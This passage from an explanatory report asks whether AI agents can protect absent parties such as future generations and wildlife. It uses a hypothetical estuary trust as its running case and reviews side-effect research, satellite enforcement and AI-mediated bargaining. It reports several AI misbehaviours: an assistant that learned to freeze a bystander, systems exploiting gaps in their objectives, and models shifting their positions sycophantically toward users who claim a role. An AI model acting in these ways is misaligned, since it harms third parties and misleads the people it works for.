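The tests were also very small. The exact version of the future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. On the same puzzle, an approximate version caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. For the exact version, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β that still let the agent earn its full reward on the current task. A commercial agent tuned in the same way would still build the quay, though it would find a less harmful way to do so if one existed.

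### Counting what others can do

Krakovna's agent protects its own future abilities, and these may differ from what other people or animals need. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed counting the effect on others instead. They included "passive or reactive processes such as climate or waterways" among these others, so in principle their method could apply to an estuary. When the agent finishes its task, it receives:

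final reward = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × F

F is an estimate of how well the others will be able to do from that point on. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ determine how much the agent cares about itself and about the others.

The revised version, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), tests three definitions of F, each reflecting a different moral position. The first has the agent maximise the others' average prospects, and the second has it protect whoever would be worst off. The third penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, but doesn't reward it for making them better off. In one test, six agents want to play with a doll, and each enters the room from a different place. The average version moves the doll closer to most of them, whereas the version that penalises only harm leaves it where it is, because moving it would make things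 worse for one agent. On the estuary, a snail's loss of its only home could barely change an average that includes thousands of port workers.

In a simulated kitchen, an agent prepares food with peanuts, and the next cook is allergic to them. An agent that considers only its own future tasks wipes the kitchen down, which would be enough if it were the next cook. An agent that also considers the next cook takes an extra step to disinfect the kitchen, which the allergic cook needs before working there. The port's system might make a mistake similar to the first agent's if it assessed the mudflats by what the port could do with them later.

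The agents in the kitchen also take turns, with the first finishing before the next enters. This is a fair model of generations, though Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for most workplaces. It introduces another problem, because an agent penalized only when it finishes may have an incentive never to finish. A mine owner can similarly put off the cost of restoring an exhausted mine by keeping it officially open.

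The method's largest gap for absent parties is that it relies on someone already having a set of estimates of what the others value and how likely each one is. For people in 2100 those estimates would be guesses, and for the snail they would come from a biologist. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that wrong estimates could make the agent harmful, and that different agents' gains may be on completely different scales. Someone would therefore have to decide how many snails are worth a pound before a caring coefficient of 1 could be interpreted.

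### Bystanders and power

More recent work measures how much control others keep, which avoids having to know what they want. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, an AI assistant and a bystander on a board of 25 squares. They measured a person's control by how strongly their actions affected the state of the board three steps later. A person has no control if every action leads to the same result. They then compared how much control the bystander had with a trained assistant and with one that acted at random.

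The trained assistant reduced the bystander's control in 27 to 96 percent of the layouts, depending on its objective and abilities. The highest figure came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps, which it learned to do whenever the bystander moved while the user was nearby. With the same abilities but the objective of increasing the user's own control, the assistant reduced the bystander's control in only 27 percent of layouts. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to go there. No assistant had an instruction to harm anyone. A port company's system could likewise harm the marsh without being told to, just by disregarding it.

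Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant equally for the bystander's control and the user's. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had reduced the bystander's control, the new objective increased it in 52 percent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. Users earned less as a result. The measure is also a poor fit for people who don't exist yet, because it requires a bystander who is already present and acting.

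*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an objective based on people's long-term power, under which an AI system should hesitate before irreversible changes and ask for confirmation. But the objective adds up power, so the system might shift it from some people to others, or from one period to another, if that increased the total. For example, people in 2100 could lose options so that people in 2030 gained more. A discount rate leads to the same trade, and here too the outcome depends on how the designer weights different times. The evidence for this proposal also comes from a gridworld.

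### Prices and limits

The trust would probably give an existing language model written instructions rather than train an agent from scratch, so the formulas would appear in the model's mandate as weights and limits. The basic choice is whether to weigh harm against benefits or to forbid some kinds of harm altogether.

With a weighted sum, the system multiplies each benefit and harm by a weight, adds them up, and chooses the option with the highest total. This can produce large benefits from small concessions. In one of the 2021 tests by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, an agent could give up 1 point to return a shared key, which saved the next agent 90 points. It returned the key once its caring coefficient, the weight it gave to the next agent's outcome, exceeded 1/90. Below that weight it kept the key, even though this prevented the next agent from finishing its task. The behaviour changed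 abruptly at the threshold, so a small error in a weight can have a large effect.

A weighted sum also sets no limit on the total loss. Suppose the estuary has 40 hectares of mud and the mandate values each at £4 million. A quay that covers 10 hectares and earns £50 million would be approved, because the mud it covers is valued at only £40 million. Three more quays like it would also be approved, and together the four would cover all the mud. A rule that at least 30 hectares must remain would permit the first quay and reject the second, however profitable it was. The trust could get a similar result by raising the price as the mud got scarcer, but only if the price of the last hectares exceeded anything the port could offer.

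Researchers disagree about whether an agent's task or the avoidance of harm should come first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that prioritizes the agent's assigned task and reduces side effects only within an allowed loss of performance. The paper's own approach puts the constraint against harm first and lets the agent pursue its objective among the options that remain. Putting the constraint first is clearly safer for the snail's last habitat, but it would be excessive for noise or traffic, since almost any building disturbs somebody.

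Limits have weaknesses too. An agent with no other reason to preserve mud will use all but the required 30 hectares, and nobody may know whether the snails need 30 or 35. A limit may also be impossible to meet from the start. Earth scientists have defined nine planetary boundaries for processes such as climate change and freshwater use, and Morris and Peng cite a 2023 assessment according to which people had already crossed six. A system that had to stay within all nine would have no permissible action, so it would need a further rule, such as not making any breach worse. Global limits also give little protection to a single estuary, because one quay does not noticeably change the state of the planet.

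The trust could set limits on irreversible losses and put prices on other losses. It would still have to decide where each limit lies and record its reasons, because the system will face pressure to exceed a limit when the gain seems large enough.

### Feedback from the Earth

Some researchers want to change the values that developers train into AI models, instead of relying on each user's instructions. *Biospheric AI* (2024) argues that AI should care for the whole planetary system, not only one species. In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (2025), Gaffney, Luers and colleagues want to guide AI development and use towards planetary stability. Both papers describe their goals more fully than the methods for reaching them.

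Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Animals and future people do not take part in these comparisons. Morris and Peng propose Reinforcement Learning from Earth Feedback, which would add information about the conditions that keep planetary systems stable. This information would come from the nine planetary boundaries, computer models of the Earth's systems, environmental sensors, and databases that record a product's effects from raw material to waste. Developers could also use the ecological knowledge of Indigenous peoples, but only with the communities' consent and under their control.

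In the paper's example, a company asks an AI system to maximise quarterly profits from production. A system trained only on human feedback considers costs, production rates and logistics. A system trained with Earth feedback would also look up the carbon emissions, water use and effects on wildlife, and then present the trade-offs instead of a single best plan. This would help if the company had overlooked the damage, but a company that already knew about it would choose the profitable plan anyway. The estuary trust might gain more than the port company, because the trust's officers want the information but lack the time to collect it.

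Even if a model only presents trade-offs, this kind of training needs a score for each answer, so somebody still has to combine the different harms into one number, which is the hardest part of the proposal. Morris and Peng accept that atmospheric carbon, extinction rates and freshwater depletion have no common unit, and that combining them requires value judgments "as consequential as any technical ones". They describe the proposal as conceptual and say balancing so many objectives in the largest models is an unsolved engineering problem. They also worry that models might learn to talk about ecological limits without reasoning about them, much as companies have published sustainability reports while concealing harmful practices.

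Slow feedback is a further difficulty. A person can compare two answers in a minute, but the environmental effects of a dredging plan may take twenty years to become clear. Training would therefore have to use predictions of the damage, and any error in those predictions would become part of the objective the model learns.

### Good numbers from California's forests

Even a measurement made honestly can be a bad target. The biodiversity convention's target for protected land had this problem, and California's forest carbon credits show in more detail how this happens.

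Under California's climate programme, companies can cover some of their emissions by buying credits from forest owners. Each credit stands for a tonne of carbon dioxide stored beyond what the forest would have stored otherwise. Nobody can observe that baseline, so the programme used the average carbon stored in similar forests in the region as a stand-in. Owners whose forests held more than this average could receive credits for much of the difference at the start.

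In *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (2022), Grayson Badgley and colleagues found that the regional averages behind these credits mixed very different kinds of forest. Suppose naturally dense coastal forest holds 150 tonnes per acre and dry inland forest holds 50. The average is 100, so a coastal owner appears to store an extra 50 tonnes per acre without changing anything. Owners of dense forests therefore had more reason to join than owners of sparse ones. Badgley and colleagues estimated that about 29 percent of the credits they analysed, representing 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, did not reflect real climate benefits. The California Air Resources Board, which runs the programme, disputed their analysis.

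If they are right, the target was met and the climate was worse off, because each empty credit allowed a company to emit a real tonne. The trees existed and the owners could measure them correctly, so this did not require fraud. The error was in the comparison, and owners could profit from it by choosing which land to enrol.

An AI system could search for such errors more thoroughly than a landowner. Krakovna and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better at finding and exploiting gaps in their objectives. If the trust told its system to keep the average snail count above a certain number at twelve survey points, the system might accept a quay that buried the mud between those points. The port company's system could look for the same gap and offer generous protection for the twelve points. The surveyors could make this harder by choosing new points at random each year, after the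 two sides have agreed their terms, and by recording things that neither system has as a target, such as young snails and the depth of the mud.

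## What have AI systems working for ecological interests changed so far?

Researchers have tested formulas for protecting other parties mostly in simulated rooms and kitchens. Systems with simpler instructions already work on behalf of real estuaries, forests and fish stocks. Some advise people before a decision, while others search satellite images for signs of rule-breaking. The evidence on advice is thin and rather discouraging. Detection has reduced forest clearing in several places, but seldom without other measures.

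### An assistant for the Tagus

The experiment closest to the trust's plan concerns the Tagus estuary near Lisbon. In *Exploring a biocentric LLM-based assistant in environmental decision-making*, Felix, Correia and Pedroso-Roussado (2026) trained a language model on ecological data about the estuary and instructed it to advise from a "biocentric" position, which gives priority to ecological concerns rather than only human ones. Participants chose a site for an imaginary university campus with help from either this assistant or a second one that took a human-centred position.

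The biocentric assistant did not significantly change which site people chose. But people who had used it reflected more on environmental impacts and ecological trade-offs when explaining their choice, according to *Can AI Speak for Nature?*, a summary by the researchers' institute, ITI.

A result that is not significant doesn't rule out a real effect. If 30 people used each assistant and 15 of those with the human-centred one chose the less damaging site, about 23 of those with the other assistant would have to choose it for a standard statistical test to count the difference as significant. An increase from 15 to 20 would matter a great deal for an estuary but would not be significant. The experiment also compared two advisers, so it doesn't show what people would have chosen without one. Participants didn't have to pay for a more expensive site, as a real council would, so a council would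 have stronger reasons to ignore the advice.

The Japanese students who represented later generations did seem to change their groups' choices. Each had a say in the group's decision, and the other members had to disagree with them face to face. People can ignore software without embarrassment, which may explain part of the difference.

Better reasons still have some value, because if a council writes down that a quay would bury the snail's habitat, a judge or a journalist can ask why it approved the quay anyway. But a council could also use such an assistant to write a more thoughtful justification for a decision it had already made. Experimenters could test for this by making the damage at the favourite site much worse for some participants. If those participants write longer explanations than the others but make the same choices, the assistant is changing only how they justify their decisions.

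### Chatbots for oceans and species

DemocracyNext, which works on new forms of democracy, found three main approaches among people trying to include other species in governance: legal rights, representation and art. Many nature chatbots are closest to art. In the installation *Sensorium Arc* (2025), visitors whisper into a device shaped like a conch shell, and an AI system answers as the ocean, using marine data and poetic language. The *Nature Avatars* project connects AI characters to remote sensors so they can describe the condition of a particular tree or watershed. Members of the Tagus team had earlier used ChatGPT to represent the river based on the microbes in its water, according to *Bauhaus of the Seas Sails* in CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

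In 2024 the company Nature Perspectives used chatbots to let visitors to Cambridge University's Museum of Zoology question 13 specimens, including a dodo and a whale skeleton. Participedia, a database of public participation methods, describes the company's work so far as mainly public engagement, education and research. The founder of Nature Perspectives hopes that officials will one day consult chatbots representing several species about an environmental question.

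These projects are art installations, so it would be unfair to judge them by how many permits they have changed. They also offer little evidence on whether an AI speaking as a snail would influence a planning committee.

Giving the snail a voice may even make the trust's job harder. *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* reports discussions in which participants found indirect ways to bring a non-human perspective into a planning scenario, without a voice or body. When a design did include either, the representation became highly sensitive to design choices. If the trust gave its snail the voice of a frightened child, the port company could reasonably ask who had chosen that voice and why. A table of snail counts signed by an officer would be duller, but to object, the company would have to dispute the counts.

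### Green opinions and low prices

The trust would probably build its system on an existing language model, and the model's attitudes would carry over into the system. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 31 models to 17 questions from a national survey in Germany with those of 2,552 people who had taken the survey. Seven of the questions concern feelings, such as worry about the environment left to future generations, and ten concern beliefs, such as whether economic growth has natural limits. Each set produces a score from 0 to 10.

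Nineteen of the models scored above the German average on both feelings and beliefs, and four scored below it on both. Most of the models, 22 in all, fell within the range that covers about two-thirds of the German population. A model's size and country of origin made no clear difference to its scores.

The models gave less generous answers when they had to name a price. Kunkel and colleagues asked them what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society and what it should cost to emit one. Most answers lay between 50 and 200 euros. The German Environment Agency put the damage at 300 euros for 2024, using a time preference rate of 1 percent. Eleven models gave figures of up to 100 euros, roughly in line with permit prices in the European carbon market, which averaged about 73 euros in 2025. These models may have repeated a familiar price. A permit price depends on how many permits governments issue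 and how much companies will pay for them, so it can be far below the cost of the damage.

The same model's answers about how much to invest in preserving ecosystems could differ by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question was in billions or trillions. A model whose questionnaire answers favor future generations may also still sell the mud at a low price. The trust should therefore write its own prices and limits into the mandate.

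Van der Ven and colleagues (2025), whom Kunkel and colleagues cite, found that chatbots preferred incremental and technical solutions and avoided blaming powerful economic actors. A public agent with the same tendency might ask the port company to use a quieter dredger without questioning whether the town needed the quay.

### When the user is a finance director

Language models tend to give users answers that seem to fit their beliefs, a weakness called sycophancy. It is related to the way a human negotiator may soften towards a pleasant or important opponent. Kunkel and colleagues tested three models for sycophancy by adding a short statement to the survey questions. The statement either assigned the model a professional role, such as "You are a CFO" (chief financial officer), or had the user claim the role, as in "I am a CFO." They then measured how far the model's two scores moved from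 their usual position, treating the scores as coordinates on a map.

| Model | Average shift when the model is given a role | Average shift when the user claims a role |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |

A shift of 1.93 would result if both scores moved by about 1.4 points. That is large, because the 31 models' usual scores all lay between 6 and 10. The role of an employee at an environmental organisation raised both scores in all three models. The role of an economic liberal tended to lower them, and the role of a finance director often did too, but by less. The models expressed less concern in roles based on German groups that oppose environmental policy, but their belief scores did not always fall.

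A representative should follow its principal's instructions and hold the same position whoever it is dealing with. The trust would want a model with a high number in the table's first column and a low one in the second. None of the models fits this description well. GPT-5.2 shifted least in response to the user, but also least in response to its assigned role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted more in response to the user's self-description than to its assigned role.

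However, the test doesn't establish how a public agent would behave. Kunkel and colleagues used each statement separately, so no model had to keep to a mandate while a finance director argued against it. The models also answered multiple-choice questions without explaining their answers, and a lower survey score doesn't show that a model would give up ten hectares of mud.

Some adjustment to the listener is good advocacy. The trust's system might discuss insurance with the finance director and breeding seasons with a biologist, as long as its request for 30 hectares stayed the same. Before using the system, the trustees could test this by sending it the same offer from a finance director, a fisherman and a councillor, and comparing how many hectares it would accept from each. They could also have one model talk to the company and another decide whether an offer meets the mandate. The second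 model would receive the offer and the surveys, but not the sender's name or arguments. If the company had broken earlier promises, an officer would have to supply that record separately.

### Clouds over the Amazon

A system that looks for violations doesn't have to bargain with the people it watches, so flattery is less of a problem. The best evidence on such systems comes from satellite monitoring that is older than today's language models. In 2004 Brazil's space institute launched DETER, which uses satellite images to find newly cleared forest in the Amazon and sends the location to Ibama, the federal environmental police. Analysts did much of the interpreting, so DETER was only partly automatic. Ibama had previously relied on its own intelligence and an anonymous hotline. Timing matters because Brazilian officers can impose more effective penalties if they catch offenders in the act.

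Within a decade, the area cleared each year fell by nearly 85 percent. Satellites account for only part of this drop. *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* lists other changes from the same period, including huge new protected areas, private agreements on soy, beef and timber, and less favourable markets. Notices for illegal clearing also rose by 36 percent and the average fine tripled during the first phase of the government's plan, according to *Lessons from the historical dynamics of environmental law enforcement*.

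The effect of enforcement is hard to isolate because officers go where clearing is worst, so a simple comparison could suggest that fines cause deforestation. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) uses cloud cover to solve this problem. DETER could not detect clearing under clouds, so it sent no alerts for cloudy areas, and officers were less likely to go there. This drop in enforcement was unrelated to how much forest people wanted to clear.

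Assunção and colleagues first estimated how much cloud cover reduced the number of fines in each Amazon municipality between 2006 and 2016. Then they estimated how forest clearing responded to these cloud-driven differences in fines. They compared each municipality with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected the whole region in a given year. They also accounted for weather, since rain comes with clouds and may itself make clearing harder.

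They concluded that 50 percent more enforcement would reduce clearing by about 25 percent on average. A municipality that issued 100 fines and lost 40 square kilometres of forest a year could expect to lose about 30 if it issued 150 fines. An earlier version of the paper, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, adds that the reduction does not come from offenders moving to neighbouring areas. The method can't show whether clearing fell because people feared being caught or because police had seized their machinery.

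At first, DETER could detect only clearings of at least 25 hectares, so a landowner could escape notice by cutting several smaller patches. From 2015, a new version detected clearings as small as 3 hectares.

### Alerts that nobody reads

Brazil had a police force ready to act on deforestation alerts, but many countries do not. GLAD, a free system developed at the University of Maryland, automatically detects tree loss in satellite images. Anyone can subscribe to its alerts for a chosen area. In *Near Real-Time Forest Monitoring Can Decrease Deforestation*, Moffette, Alix-Garcia and colleagues studied a random sample of one-kilometre-wide forested squares in 22 tropical countries. Their data ran from 2011 to 2018, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They tested separately whether clearing fell when alerts became available and when somebody subscribed.

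The availability of the alerts made no significant difference. Subscriptions reduced the probability of clearing in Africa by 18 percent compared with the average before the alerts, but had no effect on other continents. An 18 percent reduction would lower a square's chance of losing forest from 10 percent to 8.2 percent, for example. The effect was larger in protected areas and in concessions, where a company has rights to use the forest and somebody is usually responsible for the land.

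The study's result applies to places with subscribers to the alerts, not to whole countries with access to them. Eco-Business' *Satellite alerts seen helping fight deforestation in Africa* blurred this distinction by reporting that deforestation fell by 18 percent across nine central African countries after the alerts were introduced.

Global Forest Watch's *Use of GLAD Alerts Led to 18% Reduction in Deforestation* presents the study as evidence that timely information helps people intervene. That is plausible, but Global Forest Watch distributes the alerts, and nobody assigned the subscriptions at random. An organisation that subscribed may also have recently hired rangers or won a grant, so forest loss might have fallen without the alerts.

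In comments published by NASA, Moffette offered two reasons for the lack of an effect elsewhere. Indonesia and Peru already had some monitoring, so GLAD may have added little there. Colombia and Venezuela had serious political unrest. In those conditions, there might be nobody able to respond to even an excellent alert.

### Paid patrols in Peru

A randomised experiment can avoid the problem of subscribers who were already more active. In *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring in the Peruvian Amazon* (2021), Tara Slough and colleagues randomly assigned 39 of 76 Indigenous communities to a monitoring programme. Internet access was poor, so couriers travelled by river to deliver the alerts on USB drives. Each community chose members, whom the programme trained and paid to visit the locations in the alerts. These members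 reported back to their neighbours, who could confront intruders or call the authorities.

Communities in the programme lost an estimated 8.4 fewer hectares of forest each in the first year and 3.3 fewer in the second. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first year runs from 19.4 fewer hectares lost to 2.6 more, so the true effect could be large or zero. The estimated benefit was greatest where the forest was most threatened, which makes sense because patrols can only prevent clearing that would otherwise have happened.

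The programme combined alerts, training and wages, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Residents saw the monitors as new authorities over the forest, and the paid patrols partly replaced volunteer patrols, which had suffered because people left the work to others. The wages may therefore have mattered as much as the satellite alerts. The trust should consider this before spending its whole budget on software, which would leave two part-time officers to check every alert.

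### The same satellites under a different president

Brazil's DETER system kept sending alerts after Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019, and its images were sharper than they had been when deforestation was falling. But Bolsonaro disputed the figures, and his government dismissed the head of the space institute that produced them. Ibama issued fewer fines, and a new conciliation procedure delayed their collection. The area cleared each year rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018 to about 13,000 in 2021.

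Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency in 2023 and restored much of the enforcement. By 2025 annual clearing had fallen to about 5,800 square kilometres. Beef prices, drought and landowners' expectations also changed during these years, so it is unclear from these figures exactly how much enforcement contributed. Clearing had earlier nearly doubled even as satellite images improved, so good images alone are not enough to prevent it.

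This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to automate protection, because a president who could not disable the satellites could still weaken the people who received their alerts. Norway's oil fund has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since its AI tools can flag more than its managers are allowed to act on.

### Fishing boats without trackers

Detection is harder at sea because vessels move. Many large fishing vessels broadcast their position, but a crew can switch off the transmitter. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), Fernando Paolo and colleagues trained neural networks to find vessels in satellite radar images, which work at night and through clouds. They compared these detections with the public broadcasts and estimated that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems.

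Two studies published in *Science* in July 2025 used such images to look for fishing vessels in marine protected areas. Jennifer Raynor and colleagues studied about 1,400 areas that prohibit industrial fishing and found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, about a ninth of the density in unprotected coastal waters. Raphael Seguin and colleagues studied coastal protected areas more broadly, many of which permit some industrial fishing. They found industrial fishing vessels in nearly half of these areas, and about two-thirds of those vessels did not appear in public tracking data.

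The same kind of satellite covered both groups, so the technology cannot explain the difference. A clear ban probably helps, because a patrol or a court only has to show that the vessel was fishing there. However, governments often place their strictest reserves where few people fished in the first place. Neither study shows how much fishing the radar images prevented, because both measured where vessels were, not what officials did about them. The images are most immediately useful for helping a small coastguard decide where to send its only boat.

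### Detection needs somebody to act

These cases suggest that detection reduces clearing only where somebody can and will act on it. Free alerts did not reduce clearing everywhere they were available. Enforcement also seems to depend on detection, since police in the Amazon, though willing to act, issued fewer fines where clouds blocked the satellites' view.

But this explanation could become circular, because anyone can look at a failure afterwards and say that the authorities lacked the will to act. A fair test would measure, before the alerts begin, the number of inspectors, their budget and the share of fines that offenders pay, and then predict where clearing will decline. People other than the police can also act on the alerts. In Peru it was a paid neighbour, and elsewhere it might be a bank that refuses a loan or a supermarket that cancels a contract.

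On the estuary, the trust could use AI to check whether the company's dredging complies with its licence, for instance by looking for work outside the permitted months in satellite images. It should first find out who would respond to a report and how quickly. Detection could not protect the mud from the quay itself, because a quay with planning permission breaks no rule. The trust would have to persuade the council to refuse permission, and the evidence that advice works is much weaker than the evidence for detection. A record of breaches might help, since a council can dismiss a general warning about snails more easily than a list of dates on which the company broke its licence conditions.

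## Could cheap bargaining between AI agents protect absent parties?

Besides persuading the council or catching the port company in a breach, the trust could try to make a deal with the company. These deals are uncommon, partly because they take so much time and legal work. If AI agents made them much quicker and easier to negotiate, people might settle many disputes over pollution and building among themselves, and the mudflats might benefit too.

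### An oyster farm and a dredger

An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision imposes on someone who had no part in it. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the two sides could often settle a harmful externality by bargaining. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* gives an example in which fishermen pay plantation owners to grow fewer bananas, and both end up better off.

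Suppose dredging in spring instead of autumn saves the port company £100,000 a year, but the silt kills £150,000 worth of oysters on a nearby farm. If the law lets the company dredge whenever it likes, the farmer can offer it £125,000 to wait until autumn, which leaves each side £25,000 better off than with spring dredging. If the law gives the farmer a right to clean water, the company would have to pay at least £150,000 for a permission worth only £100,000 to it, so it waits until autumn. The dredging moves to autumn either way, and the entitlement, meaning the legal rule that settles who must pay whom, affects only who ends up richer.

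This result requires low transaction costs. *Coasean Bargaining to Address Environmental Externalities* describes these as the costs of information and of defining, enforcing and exchanging property rights. If the lawyers cost more than the £50,000 the two sides can gain, they won't make a deal, and a company with the right to dredge would destroy £150,000 of oysters to save £100,000. Coase knew that bargaining was often expensive, but regulation has costs too, including the lobbying that swayed the vote on gas furnaces in Los Angeles.

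Bargaining costs grow quickly with the number of people. If the silt did £300 of damage to each of 500 households instead of harming one farm, the total damage would be the same. But if taking part cost each household £150 in time and advice, bargaining would cost £75,000 and nobody would bother. If an AI agent could do the work for £1 per household, bargaining would cost £500.

### Krier's proposal

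In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could remove most of these costs. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their circumstances and bargains for them. If a child on a street has asthma, the family's agent announces a higher price for diesel lorries. A delivery lorry's agent instantly works out whether to pay the residents this "clean air fee" or take another route. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop their prices and clear the road.

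The agents could also pool claims. Krier describes a factory that plans to increase its emissions, and 10,000 residents whose agents jointly name one price for accepting the increase. Pooling claims would help the unorganised households behind the saltmarsh.

Krier would keep the state to enforce contracts and forbid acts that nobody should be able to buy permission for, such as releasing a pathogen. The state would also settle the entitlements, which Krier calls a constitutional choice. He would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and change them through democratic politics. He accepts that this choice affects more than who gets paid. A poor farmer may sell the right to pollute his land for little money because he needs cash. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and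 Richard Thaler published in 1990, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted about twice as much for it as other students would pay.

To address inequality, he suggests that governments or charities could provide basic agents for people who can't afford them, as they provide public defenders, or give everyone an allowance of computing power. That would let poor people take part in the negotiation, but a basic agent may still lose to a better one, and it doesn't give its user any money to bid with.

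### Holdouts and shifting alliances

A deal that needs everyone's consent gives each person a reason to hold out for more. Krier suggests that homeowners negotiating with a developer could each privately enter the lowest sum they would accept. Software would combine these sums into one offer, and everyone would receive the same price, so overstating one's minimum would risk the deal without increasing anyone's payment.

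This is less secure than it sounds. Suppose that nine owners would accept £10,000 each and a tenth would accept £40,000. The lowest common price that all ten would accept is £40,000, or £400,000 in total. A developer who can pay £200,000 walks away, although the owners' true minimums add up to only £130,000. The tenth owner also sets the price for everyone and so can gain by exaggerating. Paying each owner their own minimum would save the deal, but then all ten would have a reason to exaggerate. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that even with one buyer and one seller, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile sale without outside money if each side's valuation is private and it is uncertain whether a sale is worthwhile. Faster messages don't help, because people still gain by hiding their true price.

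Bargaining among three or more parties may also never settle, as *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) explains. Suppose the port, a landowner and a sailing club can share £12 million if they all agree, while any two can share £9 million without the third. An equal three-way split gives each £4 million, but two of them can leave and take £4.5 million each. The excluded party can then offer one of these two £5 million to change sides. No agreement is stable, because satisfying every possible pair would take £13.5 million, more than the £12 million available. AI agents could make these offers much faster than people and still never reach a stable agreement. Coase replied that such examples had not changed his views, and in practice a deadline or a binding signature may stop the bargaining. But someone has to impose the deadline, and its timing may determine who is left out.

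### Nobody to instruct the agent

Krier proposes subsidised agents for citizens, but none for people not yet born or for other species. A voucher would not be enough to give them one, because his agents learn what to ask for by talking to their users and watching what they choose, which is impossible with a snail or with people born in 2100. Krier also suggests letting communities decide some questions by equal votes instead of payments, but this would not help absent parties, who have neither money nor votes.

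Living people would give absent parties some protection. An owner whose house would flood without the marsh has a financial reason to defend it, because a house that floods will sell for less in 2050. Easier bargaining between AI agents would help the owner act on that reason. But the owner's financial interest extends only to what a future buyer would pay for, so it does little to protect the snail.

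Many people also care about the snail for its own sake. If two million people would each give £30 to save it, they could raise £60 million. But each person's £30 makes almost no difference, so an agent told to get its user the best deal would let the others pay. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that taxation could coordinate funding for goods that many people value for moral reasons. That would work for the snail if enough voters agreed, but the money would come from the state rather than from bargaining between agents.

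### The estuary with two starting points

Suppose the quay is worth £50 million to the port company. Under its mandate, the trust values the lost mud at £60 million, but it can raise only £2 million. Bargaining costs nothing, and both sides have excellent agents.

If the company must buy the trust's consent, it can offer up to £50 million, but the trust refuses and the mud survives. If instead the trust must pay the company to stop, the company wants at least £50 million. The trust has only £2 million, so the company builds the quay.

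In the oyster farm case, the entitlement made no difference to the dredging because the farmer could afford to pay the company to stop. A trust with £60 million could have done the same. The actual trust lacks the money, so the result depends on the law, and cheaper bargaining doesn't change that.

| Who must pay | If the quay is worth £50 million | If the quay is worth £80 million |
|---|---|---|
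| The company must buy consent | No deal, and the mud survives | The company pays £60–80 million and builds |
| The trust must pay the company to stop | The company builds | The company builds |

If the quay is worth more, the mud is destroyed in both cases. In the first, the trust receives at least £60 million, which it could use to protect a lot of marsh elsewhere. That might leave other birds, fish and future residents better off, but the snail would be extinct. The £60 million is also only the minimum the trustees chose. The company might persuade them to accept £30 million, and the snail has no way to object to either price.

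Krier's defences against holdouts would weaken the trust even if it started with the right to stop the quay. One is a tax on the value that owners claim for their property, an idea associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. At 1 percent a year, the trust would owe £600,000 for valuing its mud at £60 million. Krier would also make any coalition that blocks a project compensate the people who lose by it. The trust would then have to pay the town for the quay's lost benefits, in effect buying a right it was supposed to have already. These rules make sense for homeowners who name absurd prices, and a trust exempt from them might do the same. An outsider would need to check its valuation, as courts sometimes do when a government takes private land.

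Paying the other side also invites threats. Once the trust had paid one company to abandon a quay, another could draw up plans just to be paid for dropping them, and AI makes plausible plans easy to produce. The trust would do better to buy the building rights through a conservation easement, so that nobody else could charge it for promising not to build.

Payment works best when the absent party needs something temporary that several people can supply. Since 2014 The Nature Conservancy, an American charity, has invited rice farmers in California's Central Valley to bid for payments to keep their fields flooded for a few weeks while shorebirds migrate. Researchers counted several times as many shorebirds on these fields as on others. If one farmer asks too much, the charity can rent another field, and a poor choice lasts only one season. AI agents could help run many more such auctions. The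 trust might use them to pay for quiet weeks during the snails' breeding season, if more than one stretch of water would do.

### Cheaper deals, new costs

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) agree in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents could greatly reduce transaction costs, but warn of new problems such as congestion. For example, AI lets people apply for many more jobs, each with its own cover letter. This is sensible for each applicant but makes the market worse, because employers then spend more on screening. The port company could similarly send the trust fifty versions of an offer, and two part-time officers would have to check whether each one contained anything new.

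Some obstacles to bargaining were useful because, as a reader points out below Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's site, overcoming an obstacle can show how much somebody wants something. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring back such signals, for example by charging for posts. They also describe "pay-per-crawl", a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge AI agents for visiting. On the estuary, a £5,000 council fee for every new proposal would discourage the company from submitting trivial variations, but a £50 fee for every objection would mostly burden the trust and its neighbours.

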